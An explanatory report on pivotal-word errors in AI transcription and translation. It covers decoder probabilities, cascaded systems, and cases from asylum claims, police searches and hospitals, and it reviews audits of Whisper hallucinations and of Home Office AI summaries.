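# Flagging uncertainty on pivotal words in AI translation and transcription

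## How one word can decide a case, and why the machine gives no sign of doubt

Speech recognition turns speech into written text in the same language. Machine translation turns text or speech in one language into another. Officials and clinicians now act on the text that both produce. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) reports that healthcare, probation and policing in Britain all use speech recognisers. One of these, the Ministry of Justice's Justice Transcribe, transcribes probation meetings and then summarises them. The ministry publishes the number of meetings and an estimate of the time saved, but no figures on accuracy.

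A pivotal word is one whose misreading would change the decision based on the text. Most words in a translation or transcript can be wrong without consequence, but one Afghan asylum claim ran into trouble because an "I" had become "we". Some kinds of word are pivotal more often than others. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of word | Spoken | Written | Effect on the reader's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
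| Negation | "I did not sign it" | "I did sign it" | A denial becomes an admission |
| Number or dose | "fifteen milligrams" | "fifty milligrams" | The dose more than triples |
| Drug name | "hydroxyzine" | "hydralazine" | An antihistamine becomes a blood-pressure drug |
| Pronoun | "They hid the money" | "I hid the money" | A witness becomes a suspect |
| Date | "the thirteenth of May" | "the thirtieth of May" | An alibi covers the wrong day |
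| Kinship term | "my cousin" | "my brother" | The file gains a sibling whom earlier forms leave out |
| Place name | "Niger" | "Nigeria" | The claim concerns the wrong country |
| Modal verb | "You may answer" | "You must answer" | A right becomes a duty |

Real errors look much the same. Harrington and her co-authors ran a recent open-source speech recogniser on recordings of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester, made in a quiet room with good microphones. It transcribed "I did look at that" as "I didn't look at that", "both of us" as "both of you", and once, "Bradford" as "Brazil".

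However, there can be no fixed list of pivotal words, because whether a word is pivotal depends on the decision being made. "Tuesday" is pivotal in an alibi but not in a chat about football. In the same recordings, "I didn't know that" became "I don't know that". This change of tense would go unnoticed in most conversations, but it could matter a great deal in a fraud interview about when the suspect learned of something. To flag the right words, a system therefore needs information about both where its own text is likely to be wrong and what the reader is going to decide.

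### One token at a time

The first kind of information does exist inside the machine, at least for a moment. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, a chapter of their textbook, describe the design behind Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser. One part, the encoder, converts the sound into a sequence of numerical representations. Another part, the decoder, writes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At every step the decoder assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the audio and the tokens it has already written. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of these steps:

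p(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = p(y₁ | X) × p(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

Here X is the audio and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens. A translation model works the same way, except that X is the sentence in the source language (see the companion chapter *Machine Translation*).

Suppose a witness says "I did not see him" and a door slams over "not". After "I did", the decoder might give 0.49 to "see", 0.46 to "not" and the remaining 0.05 to everything else. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token, so the decoder writes "see". "Him" follows naturally, and the transcript reads "I did see him." The transcript would have been the same if the probabilities of "see" and "not" had been 0.99 and 0.01, because the program discards the probabilities after picking a token.

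Many systems look further ahead than greedy decoding does, because the most probable first token can lead to a poor sentence. In the textbook's toy example, "yes" has a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "ok" only 0.4, yet "ok ok" is the more probable sequence, at 0.28 against 0.20 for "yes yes". Beam search keeps several partial sentences at each step, typically five to ten in translation, and compares their total scores. It ends with several complete candidates, each with a score. A developer can pass all of them on, but an ordinary transcript or translation contains only the top one.

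So the finished text gives no sign of doubt largely because of a choice about output, and a developer could easily display the scores. It is less clear what they would mean. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* that a token's probability reflects certainty among alternatives, which is different from correctness. If a translation model divides its probability evenly between "doctor" and "physician", each gets a low score even though both are right. Only testing can show whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that words scored at 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

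The wording also offers few clues to an error. The decoder conditions each token on the text before it and has learned from vast amounts of ordinary prose, so its mistakes tend to be passable sentences. When one Yorkshire or Midlands speaker said "I were like- just messing about", the recogniser wrote "I don't like just messing about", which makes the grammar standard but adds a negation. Harrington and colleagues judged that 26.5% of the substituted words in their transcripts made sense in context and resembled the sounds spoken, but changed the meaning. A reader without the recording has almost no chance of spotting these. The researchers, who were trained in phonetics, could not make out 69 stretches of speech themselves. The recogniser wrote words for 57 of them and left out the other 12 without marking a gap.

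### What gets lost between the stages

A single text often passes through several models. For example, a speech recogniser transcribes a patient's Pashto, a translation model translates the transcript into English, and a language model summarises the translation in a note. Each model after the first receives only one version of the text, with no uncertainty marked.

Sperber and Paulik (2020), in *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise*, set out what this costs. Ideally the system would choose the translation T that is best across every possible transcript S of the audio X, weighting each transcript by its probability:

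T̂ = argmax over T of Σ_S P(T | S) · P(S | X)

Nobody can compute that sum over all transcripts, so the basic chain keeps only the most probable one. When a patient names a dose, for example, the recogniser might give 0.52 to "fifteen" and 0.48 to "fifty". The translation model then receives a sentence containing only "fifteen" and gives 0.99 to the English equivalent. A flag based on the translation model's probabilities would use that 0.99, although the chance that the number is right is only a little over one half. The summariser works from the translation, and by the end of the chain neither the text nor the scores show that the number was in doubt.

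Sperber and Paulik also point out that even an error-free transcript drops tone of voice, which sometimes determines the meaning. Their example is "this is my niece, Lucy", which may introduce Lucy or address her. The two readings need quite different sentences in Japanese, and a translation model that works from the transcript doesn't have the intonation that would show which one the speaker meant.

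Researchers have tried for decades to give translation systems more than one possible transcript, using lists of the best few or lattices, which are compact networks of competing words. *Neural Lattice-to-Sequence Models for Uncertain Inputs* (2017) includes a Spanish sentence whose best transcript was missing the word "ideal". The lattice contained the word, and the model that used the lattice translated it. The paper labels the example cherry-picked, and the rest of the translation was garbled.

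A simpler idea is to tell the next model that its input may contain mistakes. Jung and Choi (2026) tested this in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*. They turned 1,500 Korean questions into synthetic speech, added noise, transcribed the audio with Whisper and gave the transcripts to four language models, along with a passage containing the answer. An error in one character could change the question: "the calendar of the Qing dynasty" became "the calendar of the first dynasty". Adding a sentence that warned of recognition errors and asked the model to infer the original intent made almost no difference to the two larger models and made the two smaller ones worse. This is not very surprising, since a blanket warning doesn't identify which word is doubtful. A model that took the audio directly did better than the chain of transcription and language model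 at every noise level, though Jung and Choi tested only one such model.

Chains remain common all the same. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) compares the designs now in use:

- three-stage chains of recogniser, translation model and synthetic voice;
- two-stage chains, in which one model goes straight from speech to translated text and another voices it;
- end-to-end models, which go from speech to speech;
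- speech language models, which are large language models that accept audio.

*Hearing to Translate* (2025) found chains the most reliable overall, though the best speech language models matched or beat them in several settings and coped better with noise. Commercial products have also widened their reach. Meta's Muse Voice Transcribe, launched in September 2026, transcribes live speech, labels the speakers and was trained on more than 70 languages (Stasimioti, 2026, *Meta Launches Muse Voice Transcribe for Multilingual Transcription*). Replacing a chain with one model removes the handovers, but it does not by itself show readers where the output is uncertain, because a single model can also discard alternative wordings and print one string.

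### Four sources of doubt

Doubt about a word can come from unclear audio, the speaker's ambiguous wording, gaps in what the model learned, or its tendency to produce text where there was no speech. The source matters because asking the speaker helps in only some of these cases.

**Unclear audio** is the familiar problem, caused by noise, distance from the microphone or two people talking at once. Jurafsky and Martin give rough error rates from 2023–24 of 1.4% for clearly read audiobooks and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. Short words are especially prone to error. In casual speech a pronoun often shrinks to one unstressed vowel, which gives the recogniser little sound to work with. If the speaker is still in the room, asking them to repeat what they said usually solves the problem. With an old recording, someone has to listen again.

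The source can be ambiguous even when the audio is perfect. English "my uncle" has no single equivalent in a language with separate words for a mother's brother and a father's brother. Asking the speaker to repeat it doesn't help, because they will say "my uncle" again. The way to resolve the ambiguity is to ask whether the uncle is the mother's brother or the father's, which often only the speaker can answer.

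**A gap in the model's knowledge** may concern one term or an entire language. In the Bradford and Leicester recordings, "Gurmukhi", the script used for Punjabi, became "good monkey". Jurafsky and Martin give a rough error rate of 51.2% for transcribing Swahili sentences read aloud by volunteers. If the model doesn't know a single term, the speaker can spell or explain it. But if it handles the whole language or dialect badly, the question to the speaker and the answer both pass through the same weak system, so it is sensible to bring in a human interpreter.

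**Invention**, usually called hallucination, is fluent text with no basis in the input. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Beyond WER* from a simulated consultation about a dull ache in the right ankle. After the researchers added noise to the recording, the transcript also contained a question about blood in the stool and the words "I take Metformin". Asking the patient to repeat these words would not help, because nobody said them. The question "Do you take metformin?" would expose the invention, but only if something prompted the system to ask it. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) found in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* that Whisper's own confidence values are poor at separating inventions from other errors. The dependable check is to compare the text with the audio.

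These categories overlap, because guessing at unclear audio becomes close to invention when a whole minute is muffled rather than a single word.

### Counting errors

The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate, which compares the output with a careful human transcript:

word error rate = (substituted words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

Word error rate counts every error the same. Harrington and colleagues show this with the four-word sentence "I was at home". "He was at home", "I was home" and "I was not at home" each contain one error, so each scores 25%. The problem is worse in longer texts, where one wrong word in 1,000 gives a rate of only 0.1%, whether the word is "um" or "not". A transcript that drops fifty "um"s from the same 1,000 words scores 5%, fifty times as high, but may be safe to act on.

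Jiang and colleagues transcribed 272 simulated medical consultations with Whisper and had a language model turn each transcript into a structured note. They then repeated the process with mild background noise from offices, cafeterias and traffic, and changed nothing else. The word error rate rose only from 16.54% to 17.25%, but the share of notes rated unsafe doubled from 13.6% to 27.2%. Another language model rated the notes using a list of facts that physicians had checked, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the same model rated both sets. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with human raters. Two clinicians judged how far the errors in 298 patient utterances would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition, and word error rate correlated poorly with their judgements.

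One partial remedy is to measure errors only on the words that matter. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) reports a separate error rate for sums of money, because errors in those words cost money in a negotiation. This works when people know in advance which words are pivotal, but in an asylum interview they can't be certain.

Judging a system that flags doubtful words requires two further measures. Recall is the share of real errors that the system flags, and precision is the share of its flags that mark real errors. Either is easy to achieve alone. For example, a system that flagged every word of a 1,000-word transcript with one mistake would have 100% recall but 0.1% precision.

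## Case reports from asylum, policing, courts and hospitals

### A changed pronoun in an asylum claim

A Pashto-speaking Afghan woman seeking asylum in the United States said in her first interviews that she had gone through an event alone. An automated tool then translated "I" in her written statement as "we". A judge found the two accounts inconsistent and rejected her claim. In 2020 Uma Mirkhail, who works with the translator network Respond Crisis Translation, reviewed the papers and traced the inconsistency to the translation. Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) includes Mirkhail's account.

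A flag on "we" could have changed this result if it had come before the woman filed her statement. She could have immediately answered the question "Were you alone, or were other people with you?" A flag in the filed English translation would also have given the judge a reason to check the Pashto before treating the difference as a contradiction. However, Rest of World does not name the tool, and nobody knows what probability it gave to "I". If it gave "we" a high probability, a flag based on its own scores would not have appeared.

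Respond Crisis Translation is also the source of an often repeated figure of 40%. Its founder, Ariel Koren, told the news site Context in 2023 that one of the group's translators had estimated that 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on had run into problems because of machine translation. This secondhand estimate comes with no number of cases and no definition of a problem. In the Rest of World article, Muhammed Yaseen, from the group's Afghan team, instead expected that at least 40% of decisions on refugees' applications would be incorrect if people relied on machines. The two versions may come from the same remark, and neither is a count. A translator at a crisis organisation also tends to see a case after something has gone wrong, so even a careful count from his files would not describe Afghan claims in general.

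Context describes another applicant, a Brazilian man it calls Carlos, who cannot read. During six months in immigration detention, he dictated his asylum papers into a translation app on a tablet. The form that reached the court had the wrong city and state, and some of its sentences were reversed. Samara Zuza, a translator who later worked with him, thinks his first attempts to get out of detention were rejected because of these mistakes. Flagging one word would have done little, because there were errors throughout the form and Carlos could not have read a highlighted word. He needed a system that asked him questions aloud in Portuguese, or one that warned staff that the form was not fit to send.

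### Permission to search a car

On 21 September 2017, a Kansas state trooper, Ryan Wolting, stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very little English. Wolting typed his questions into Google Translate on a laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen. By his own account, Wolting typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car". The likely translation was "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" But "buscar" means to search for something, while the verb for a police search of a car is "registrar". Google Translate rendered the Spanish sentence back into English as "Can I find the car".

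Cruz-Zamora answered "Ah, okay. Yeah… yeah. Go. Yes." Wolting took this as consent and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. In *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the US District Court for the District of Kansas ruled that the government had not proved clear and informed consent, and excluded the drugs from evidence. The in-car camera had recorded Cruz-Zamora's answers, but nobody had kept the typed questions or their translations, so the judge could not establish what he had said "Yes" to. An interpreter who reviewed the recording counted nine times that Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand.

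The prosecution argued that Wolting had relied on the translation in good faith, and that an officer who speaks no Spanish cannot check a human interpreter either. The judge replied that it might be reasonable to use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search. The tool is just as likely to make a mistake in both cases, but more depends on the answer when an officer is asking for consent to a search.

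A confidence score probably would not have caught this error. "Buscar" is a common and often correct translation of "search", so the model may well have given it a high probability. Backtranslation would have been more useful, because "Can I find the car" is plainly the wrong question. Asking the trooper whether he meant to look for the car or look inside it would also have been more useful. But the driver had already given Wolting nine warnings, and Wolting rephrased some questions and carried on, so one more warning on the screen might not have stopped him.

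The translation alone may not determine whether a court finds that a driver consented to a search. In the Texas case *United States v. Salas Antuna* (2017), an officer who had used Google Translate to learn how to ask for consent said "Puedo buscar?" while pointing to his eyes and the vehicle. The court accepted the search. The officer had first asked in English, and the driver had responded by opening the trunk, which suggested that he understood.

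A Pennsylvania trooper had much clearer signs of trouble in December 2018, according to The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a blog post by a working interpreter. He and the driver, Vismani Canales Carmenates, passed a phone back and forth. Google Translate left some of the driver's long answers untranslated and rendered another as a string of words about a bear, a girl and a suitcase. The trooper then asked for permission to search the luggage and the car, and believed he had it. The courts suppressed the evidence. The output was visibly bad even without a flag. A better design would have had the app refuse to translate the request for consent and tell the trooper to use a written form. The trooper had Spanish consent forms, translated by professionals, in his vehicle.

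Fluent errors are more dangerous because the reader has no such clue. In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption that meant roughly "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew. Relying on the Hebrew, Israeli police arrested him and questioned him for several hours. The Professional Interpreter cites contemporary reports that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the caption before the arrest. A warning on the words "attack them" could have prompted the police to have an Arabic speaker check the caption, which would have taken seconds, but only if the warning had stayed with the translation when it passed from Facebook to the police.

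### A letter and a recording as evidence

In October 2026 a British immigration tribunal considered a witness letter that ChatGPT had translated from Arabic. *AA v SOSHD*, a barrister's commentary named after the case, quotes the judge's account (Lee, 2026). The appellant was challenging the refusal of his protection claim. The witness, YR, wrote that he knew the appellant from political activity in Egypt. The English version said that the appellant was a distinguished member of the Muslim Brotherhood. The appellant's solicitors filed the letter without noticing that it ended with a typical chatbot offer to rewrite the text as an affidavit or in "more neutral wording".

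The judge noticed that YR had changed his account of how the letter was translated. YR had first said that his daughter translated it. He now explained that he had written it in Arabic, had ChatGPT translate it and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. Nobody identified a mistranslation. The government's representative objected that YR's evidence went further than the appellant's own account of his involvement, but did not argue that the letter deserved less weight because of the AI translation.

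A flag could have been useful on that point. Suppose, for illustration, that the Arabic behind "distinguished" could also have meant "well known". Part of the gap between the two accounts would then have come from the translation, as it did in the Afghan case. An alternative reading beside the word would have let the judge ask YR, who was there giving evidence, which he meant. The stray sentence showed that a chatbot had handled the letter, but not which words were uncertain. The daughter's comparison was a safeguard, but nothing directed her to the words that might decide the appeal.

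This example, from a Florida murder investigation, differs because it contains no known error by a person or a machine. In October 2024 a Miami detective questioned a suspect in Spanish for just over three hours about the killing of the singer El Taiger. The suspect, who maintained his innocence, described the victim's laboured breathing as "roncando" ("snoring") and imitated the sound. Peter Kashatus, who transcribes and translates recordings for criminal cases, uses this interrogation to explain how such transcripts are made in *From Roncando to the Record* (2026), written for the American Translators Association. The transcriber sets the Spanish and the English side by side and includes every cough and half-finished word, because a court may use any of it against the suspect.

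Kashatus reports no dispute over the word and no effect on the case. Still, a lawyer who reads only "snoring" may picture someone asleep, but the suspect was describing someone struggling to breathe. A flag that linked the word to that moment in the video would let the lawyer hear the imitation. Kashatus also mentions a professional guideline of one hour's work for each minute of audio. At that rate, this interrogation would take 188 hours, which helps explain why police forces and lawyers find automatic transcription attractive.

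### "Intoxicado"

In 1980 relatives brought Willie Ramirez, an 18-year-old baseball player, to a hospital in South Florida in a coma. They spoke Cuban Spanish and said that he was "intoxicado". In NPR's *In the hospital, a bad translation can destroy a life* (2014), the medical interpreter Helen Eby explains that the word describes someone made ill by something they ingested, whether food, a drug or anything else. The doctors took the word to mean "intoxicated" and treated him for a deliberate drug overdose. He actually had bleeding in the brain, which left him quadriplegic.

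Nobody called in a neurologist for two days. The lawsuit that followed claimed that Ramirez could have walked out of the hospital if a neurosurgeon had seen him earlier. Canopy's *Intoxicado*, a language-technology vendor's blog post, quotes a *Health Affairs* account that puts the word at the centre of the confusion. According to the same account, the first physical examination pointed towards an overdose. Gail Price-Wise's book about the case has both "mistranslation" and "prejudice" in its subtitle. The word was therefore one of several causes, although people usually retell the story as if it were the only one.

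A note beside "intoxicated" saying "may mean food poisoning" would have given the doctors a reason to ask what Ramirez had eaten. It might also have led them to reconsider the diagnosis, though an examination had seemed to confirm it. No machine was involved, but the failure looks much like the Kansas one. The listeners heard a familiar word that fitted what they expected, so they had no reason to ask about it.

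### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, now uses a large language model to summarise interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. A caseworker who reads the summary is one step further from what the applicant said than one who reads the transcript. Open Rights Group warned in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) that the risk of misinterpretation is greater when the applicant's first language is not English. The group campaigns against the tool, but it also obtained much of the public information about it.

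The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week trials in 2024. Decision-makers given AI summaries took an average of 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts than a comparison group. Specialists read every summary first and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. In a survey with only 26 usable responses, 23% of users, probably six people, were not fully confident in the summaries. A sample of decisions showed similar quality in both groups, but the evaluation could not show how faulty summaries affect decisions, because the specialists had already removed the ones they judged faulty.

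That safeguard did not carry over into everyday use. All asylum caseworkers received the tool in April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report based on ministers' answers and letters and on freedom of information responses. Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July. The group estimates that the ministry handled about 70,000 cases in those months, so the specialists checked roughly 0.3% of the summaries.

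Of 203 AI summaries of Home Office asylum interviews, 139 passed an initial check and 45 (22%) failed, according to Illingworth (2026) in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (Electronic Immigration Network, 2026) confirms the percentage. Summaries that failed or raised a query went to a second review, where reviewers looked at 56 and failed 30, or 15% of the original 203.

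The Open Rights Group contrasts both percentages with the 9% from the trials, but the reviewers applied different tests. In the trials, the specialists could withdraw a summary for missing information alone. In the later checks, a summary fails only if it is useless for getting to know the case or scores 2 or below for consistency. Illingworth found that reviewers also score whether a summary includes the most important facts, but a low score on this cannot make it fail. The newer figures may therefore not reflect omissions that the specialists in the trials would have caught.

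The Home Office has published no test of whether summaries keep the doubts noted in a transcript. Suppose a transcript reads "my brother (interpreter: or cousin) hid the papers". If the summary reads "the applicant's brother hid the papers", a reviewer could easily pass it as consistent. The summaries in the trials did not cite the transcript, because the designers wanted to limit technical complexity, so a caseworker who wondered about "brother" would have had to search the whole document. The summarising tool could instead copy every such note word for word and give its page number. The Home Office has refused to release the prompt, so nobody outside the ministry can tell whether the tool has instructions to do this. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner also ruled that the ministry could withhold the information a requester wanted about the evaluation of the trials (ICO's *Secretary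 of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

The government's main defence is that people still make the decisions. Norris (2026) stated in *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, that decision-makers must read all the evidence in a case. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that caseworkers have no duty to verify the tool's output against the source. Both can be true, since a person can read fifty pages without checking the summary against them line by line. Illingworth goes further, arguing that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That seems too strong, because a good overview can make a long document quicker to read, and users in the trials described the summary as a refresher. But if caseworkers read the summary first, a missing "or cousin" may affect how they read the rest of the evidence.

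Applicants could often settle such a doubt in a sentence. They can correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them that AI produced one. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays that the borders inspector has asked the Open Rights Group for more information while drawing up next year's inspections.

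### Where no interpreter is available

Officials may still have reason to use machine translation when no interpreter is available. Grosdidier (2019), in *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way*, points out that American police officers cannot expect to get an interpreter on demand at the roadside. Tarjimly, a nonprofit that connects refugees with volunteer interpreters, had four times as many requests for Afghan languages in 2022 as before. Carlos spent months unable to talk to immigration officials or even to the other detainees. For someone in his position, the alternative to a poor translation may be no translation at all, which can be just as harmful. A patient may be unable to describe a pain, or an applicant may miss a deadline, and there is no mistranslated word to show that language was the cause.

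Organisations that work with refugees differ on how far to rely on machine translation. The Refugee Translation Project in New York uses only human translators, despite the demand for Dari and Pashto. Tarjimly's chief operations officer, Sara Haj-Hassan, told Rest of World that machine translations were not yet trustworthy without human review. But human review is hardest to arrange where machine translation is most tempting, because the reviewer also has to know the language.

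The case for using a machine is strongest when there is no alternative, but the officers in the police cases had one. Wolting did not know that a live translator was available, and the Pennsylvania trooper did not use his Spanish forms. In both stops, a system that recognised a request for consent could have directed the officer to the better option. When no interpreter can be reached, a system can let simple exchanges continue and flag the few answers that should wait for a person, much as the Kansas judge treated a driver's destination differently from his consent.

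### How far case reports can be trusted

Case reports show how harm happens, and a single well-documented case is enough to prove that a particular chain of events can occur. In the Afghan claim, readers can follow one pronoun from the applicant's statement to the judge's refusal. The Kansas ruling shows that the court needed a record of the questions and didn't have one, which an error rate would not show.

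These case reports cannot show how often the problem occurs, because nobody knows how many translations people relied on without trouble. The people who collect the reports also have interests. Respond Crisis Translation and The Professional Interpreter speak for human translators, Canopy sells language technology, and the Home Office is defending a tool it has already introduced. These interests affect which stories they look for and tell, but do not make their accounts false.

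Repetition can make the evidence look larger than it is. OECD's *AI Translation Errors Jeopardize US Asylum Cases*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists articles from five outlets, but all five carried the same news agency story. That story relies heavily on Respond Crisis Translation, as does the Rest of World article.

The courts also filter which cases are recorded. A driver asks a judge to exclude evidence only if the search found something, so a misunderstood request to search leaves no ruling if the trunk was empty. An asylum applicant has little reason to challenge a mistranslation that helped the claim. Many errors are never found, because someone who knows both languages has to compare the translation with the original. Without Mirkhail, the Afghan woman would have remained in the files as an applicant who contradicted herself. Published cases may therefore overstate or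 understate the problem, and readers cannot tell which from the cases alone. Most of the machine translations described here also date from 2017 to 2020, so even a complete count of their errors would be a poor guide to the systems now in use.

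## Audits of real transcripts and translations

To measure how often errors occur, researchers have to check the output for a fixed set of recordings or documents, whether or not anyone complained. Several teams have done this for speech recognisers and translation tools, mostly with medical material, and found error rates from about 1% to 97%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted as an error and whether they counted by clip, sentence or document.

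### Invented phrases in Whisper transcripts

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for whole phrases and sentences that Whisper had made up. Their recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews in which people talk about their lives, retell fairy tales and describe pictures. Some of the 437 speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and makes it harder to produce speech, and the rest were a control group. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments averaging ten seconds and ran each one through Whisper twice in the spring of 2023.

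The researchers ran every segment through Whisper twice because invented text tends to change from one run to the next. After one speaker's few words about bread and peanut butter, Whisper added a mixing bowl of softened butter in the first run and sticks dipped in egg wash in the second. A program picked out the segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and were longer than the human transcript. People checked those and confirmed inventions in 187, or 1.4% of all segments. This is probably an undercount, since the program would have missed any invention that came out the same both times.

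Over the two runs, 312 transcripts contained invented text, and Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of these as harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo and stereotypes appeared in 19%, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and false authority, such as web addresses or thanks to viewers, in 8%. These categories overlap only partly with pivotal words. "Thank you for watching" at the end of a Cinderella story counts as harmful, although it is hard to imagine a decision depending on it. Whisper also added "That's my daughter" to a story about a cat in a tree. In an asylum interview, the same addition could record a child the applicant doesn't have. The study searched only for added text, so it didn't count omissions such as a missing "not".

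Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The researchers suspected that pauses contributed, since 41% of the average aphasia segment contained no speech, compared with 15% in the control group. In their statistical model, each extra second without speech raised the odds of invented text by about 7%. Aphasia was still associated with higher odds after they adjusted for pauses, though this association was weaker in some of their other analyses. Pauses alone are a poor warning sign. Among speakers with aphasia, segments with invented text were 42.4% non-speech and those without it were 40.6%, so a system that flagged every long pause would mostly flag segments with no invented text.

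An update to Whisper in late November 2023 provided better, though unplanned, evidence about silence. It made Whisper skip silent stretches, and in December only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text. Some drop was likely anyway, because a segment may produce invented text on one run and not the next, but in the spring these segments had done so in 83% of runs. Nine of the 12 came from speakers with aphasia.

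Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through six other systems, from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and found no comparable invented text, so the audio did not make invention unavoidable. But they had chosen these segments because Whisper failed on them, which favored the other systems. A fair ranking would also need to include the segments on which each of those systems did worst.

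### Clinics and courtrooms

The Associated Press brought these findings to a wider public in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024). Burke and Schellmann reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla, which transcribes and summarises appointments. Nabla estimated that the tool had handled 7 million appointments. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts". Schellmann also co-authored the academic study, so the two accounts are not independent.

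The article includes much higher figures than 1.4%. A researcher who studied public meetings found inventions in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected, and a developer found them in nearly all of his 26,000. These are informal reports, but they are less at odds with the academic study than they look, because a meeting is far longer than ten seconds. In the AphasiaBank test a single run of a single segment went wrong about 1.2% of the time (312 of 26,280 transcripts). A 15-minute appointment contains 90 such segments. If each carried the same risk independently, the chance of at least one invention would be:

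1 − 0.988⁹⁰ ≈ 66%

For an hour-long meeting it would be about 99%. In practice, invented passages cluster in bad stretches of audio, so these results are too high. They also describe the Whisper of early 2023, not the version Nabla had adapted to medical language. Still, they show how a rate that seems negligible per clip can affect most documents.

Nabla replied that it knew about the problem and was working on it, and that clinicians had to edit and approve each note. However, its tool deleted the audio, for what the company called "data safety reasons". If a doctor wonders the next morning whether the patient said "fifteen" or "fifty", neither the doctor nor an auditor has anything to check the note against. Without the audio, a flag is useful only while the patient is still in the room or the doctor still remembers the conversation.

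The Irish Courts Service's AI transcription system helps judges and staff find a passage in a long hearing, then directs them to check it against the recording. Testers went through more than 30,000 words from courthouses around the country and found 585 errors, according to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026). Poor audio caused more trouble than regional accents. The service put the word error rate at 2.2%, although 585 errors in 30,000 words would be just under 2%. Both rates are low for spontaneous speech, but a five-hour sitting might still contain 40,000 words, and so around 800 errors. The published count doesn't show how many errors fall on pivotal words.

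Users of these systems sometimes report time saved rather than accuracy. St George's, a London hospital that tried an AI scribe in its emergency department, announced that the tool had halved the time clinicians spent on paperwork and saved each of them 47 minutes a shift. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't measure how often the notes contained errors, such as a wrong dose.

A scribe's language model can add errors even when the text it receives is correct. In *The quality and safety of using generative AI*, researchers had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, turn 100 discharge summaries into instructions for patients, with no speech recogniser involved. They found potentially harmful problems in 18 of the 100, including invented content in six and new medications in three. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but Jiang and colleagues found a similar share of unsafe notes in 2026, even without added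 noise.

### Clips on which seven recognisers disagreed

Speech recognisers other than Whisper also invent text. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models on earnings calls, in which company executives talk to investors. The collection holds 57,390 clips, most a few seconds long, with speakers from 27 countries.

Listening to all of these for seven systems would have been very expensive, so the researchers looked for the clips most likely to cause errors. For every pair of models, they treated one model's transcript as correct and calculated the other's word error rate against it. Audio is probably difficult when good recognisers disagree about it, so they ranked the clips by average disagreement and worked down from the top.

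Two people then listened to each clip independently and marked every word that had "no phonetic correspondence" to the audio. "Good monkey" for "Gurmukhi" would not count, because it sounds like what the speaker said. A third person settled disagreements. The annotators threw out clips that had no speech, had several people talking at once, or were mostly in another language, which left 3,611. Of the models tested, CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper that other researchers had retrained partly to reduce hallucinations, hallucinated on the fewest clips (21.4%), and the older Whisper large v2 on the most (43.8%).

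These rates come from clips the researchers chose for their difficulty, so they don't represent everyday use. The 3,611 clips make up 6% of the collection. If none of the other clips contained a hallucination, the rate across the whole collection would be about 1.3% for the best model and 2.7% for the worst. The true rates must be somewhat higher, since the unchecked clips surely contain some hallucinations. Still, these minimum rates are close to the 1.4% from AphasiaBank, which is some evidence that neither result is peculiar to its recordings.

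Barański and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o mini to rate how serious the hallucinations were. It rated as severe, meaning that they contradicted or changed the meaning, more than a quarter of the hallucinations from Whisper large v3, CrisperWhisper and Nvidia's Parakeet, and over 38% of those from Whisper large v2 and Nvidia's two Canary models. GPT-4o mini graded each case five times and its grades mostly agreed, but this does not show that they were accurate, and the same model did badly when the researchers asked it to detect hallucinations.

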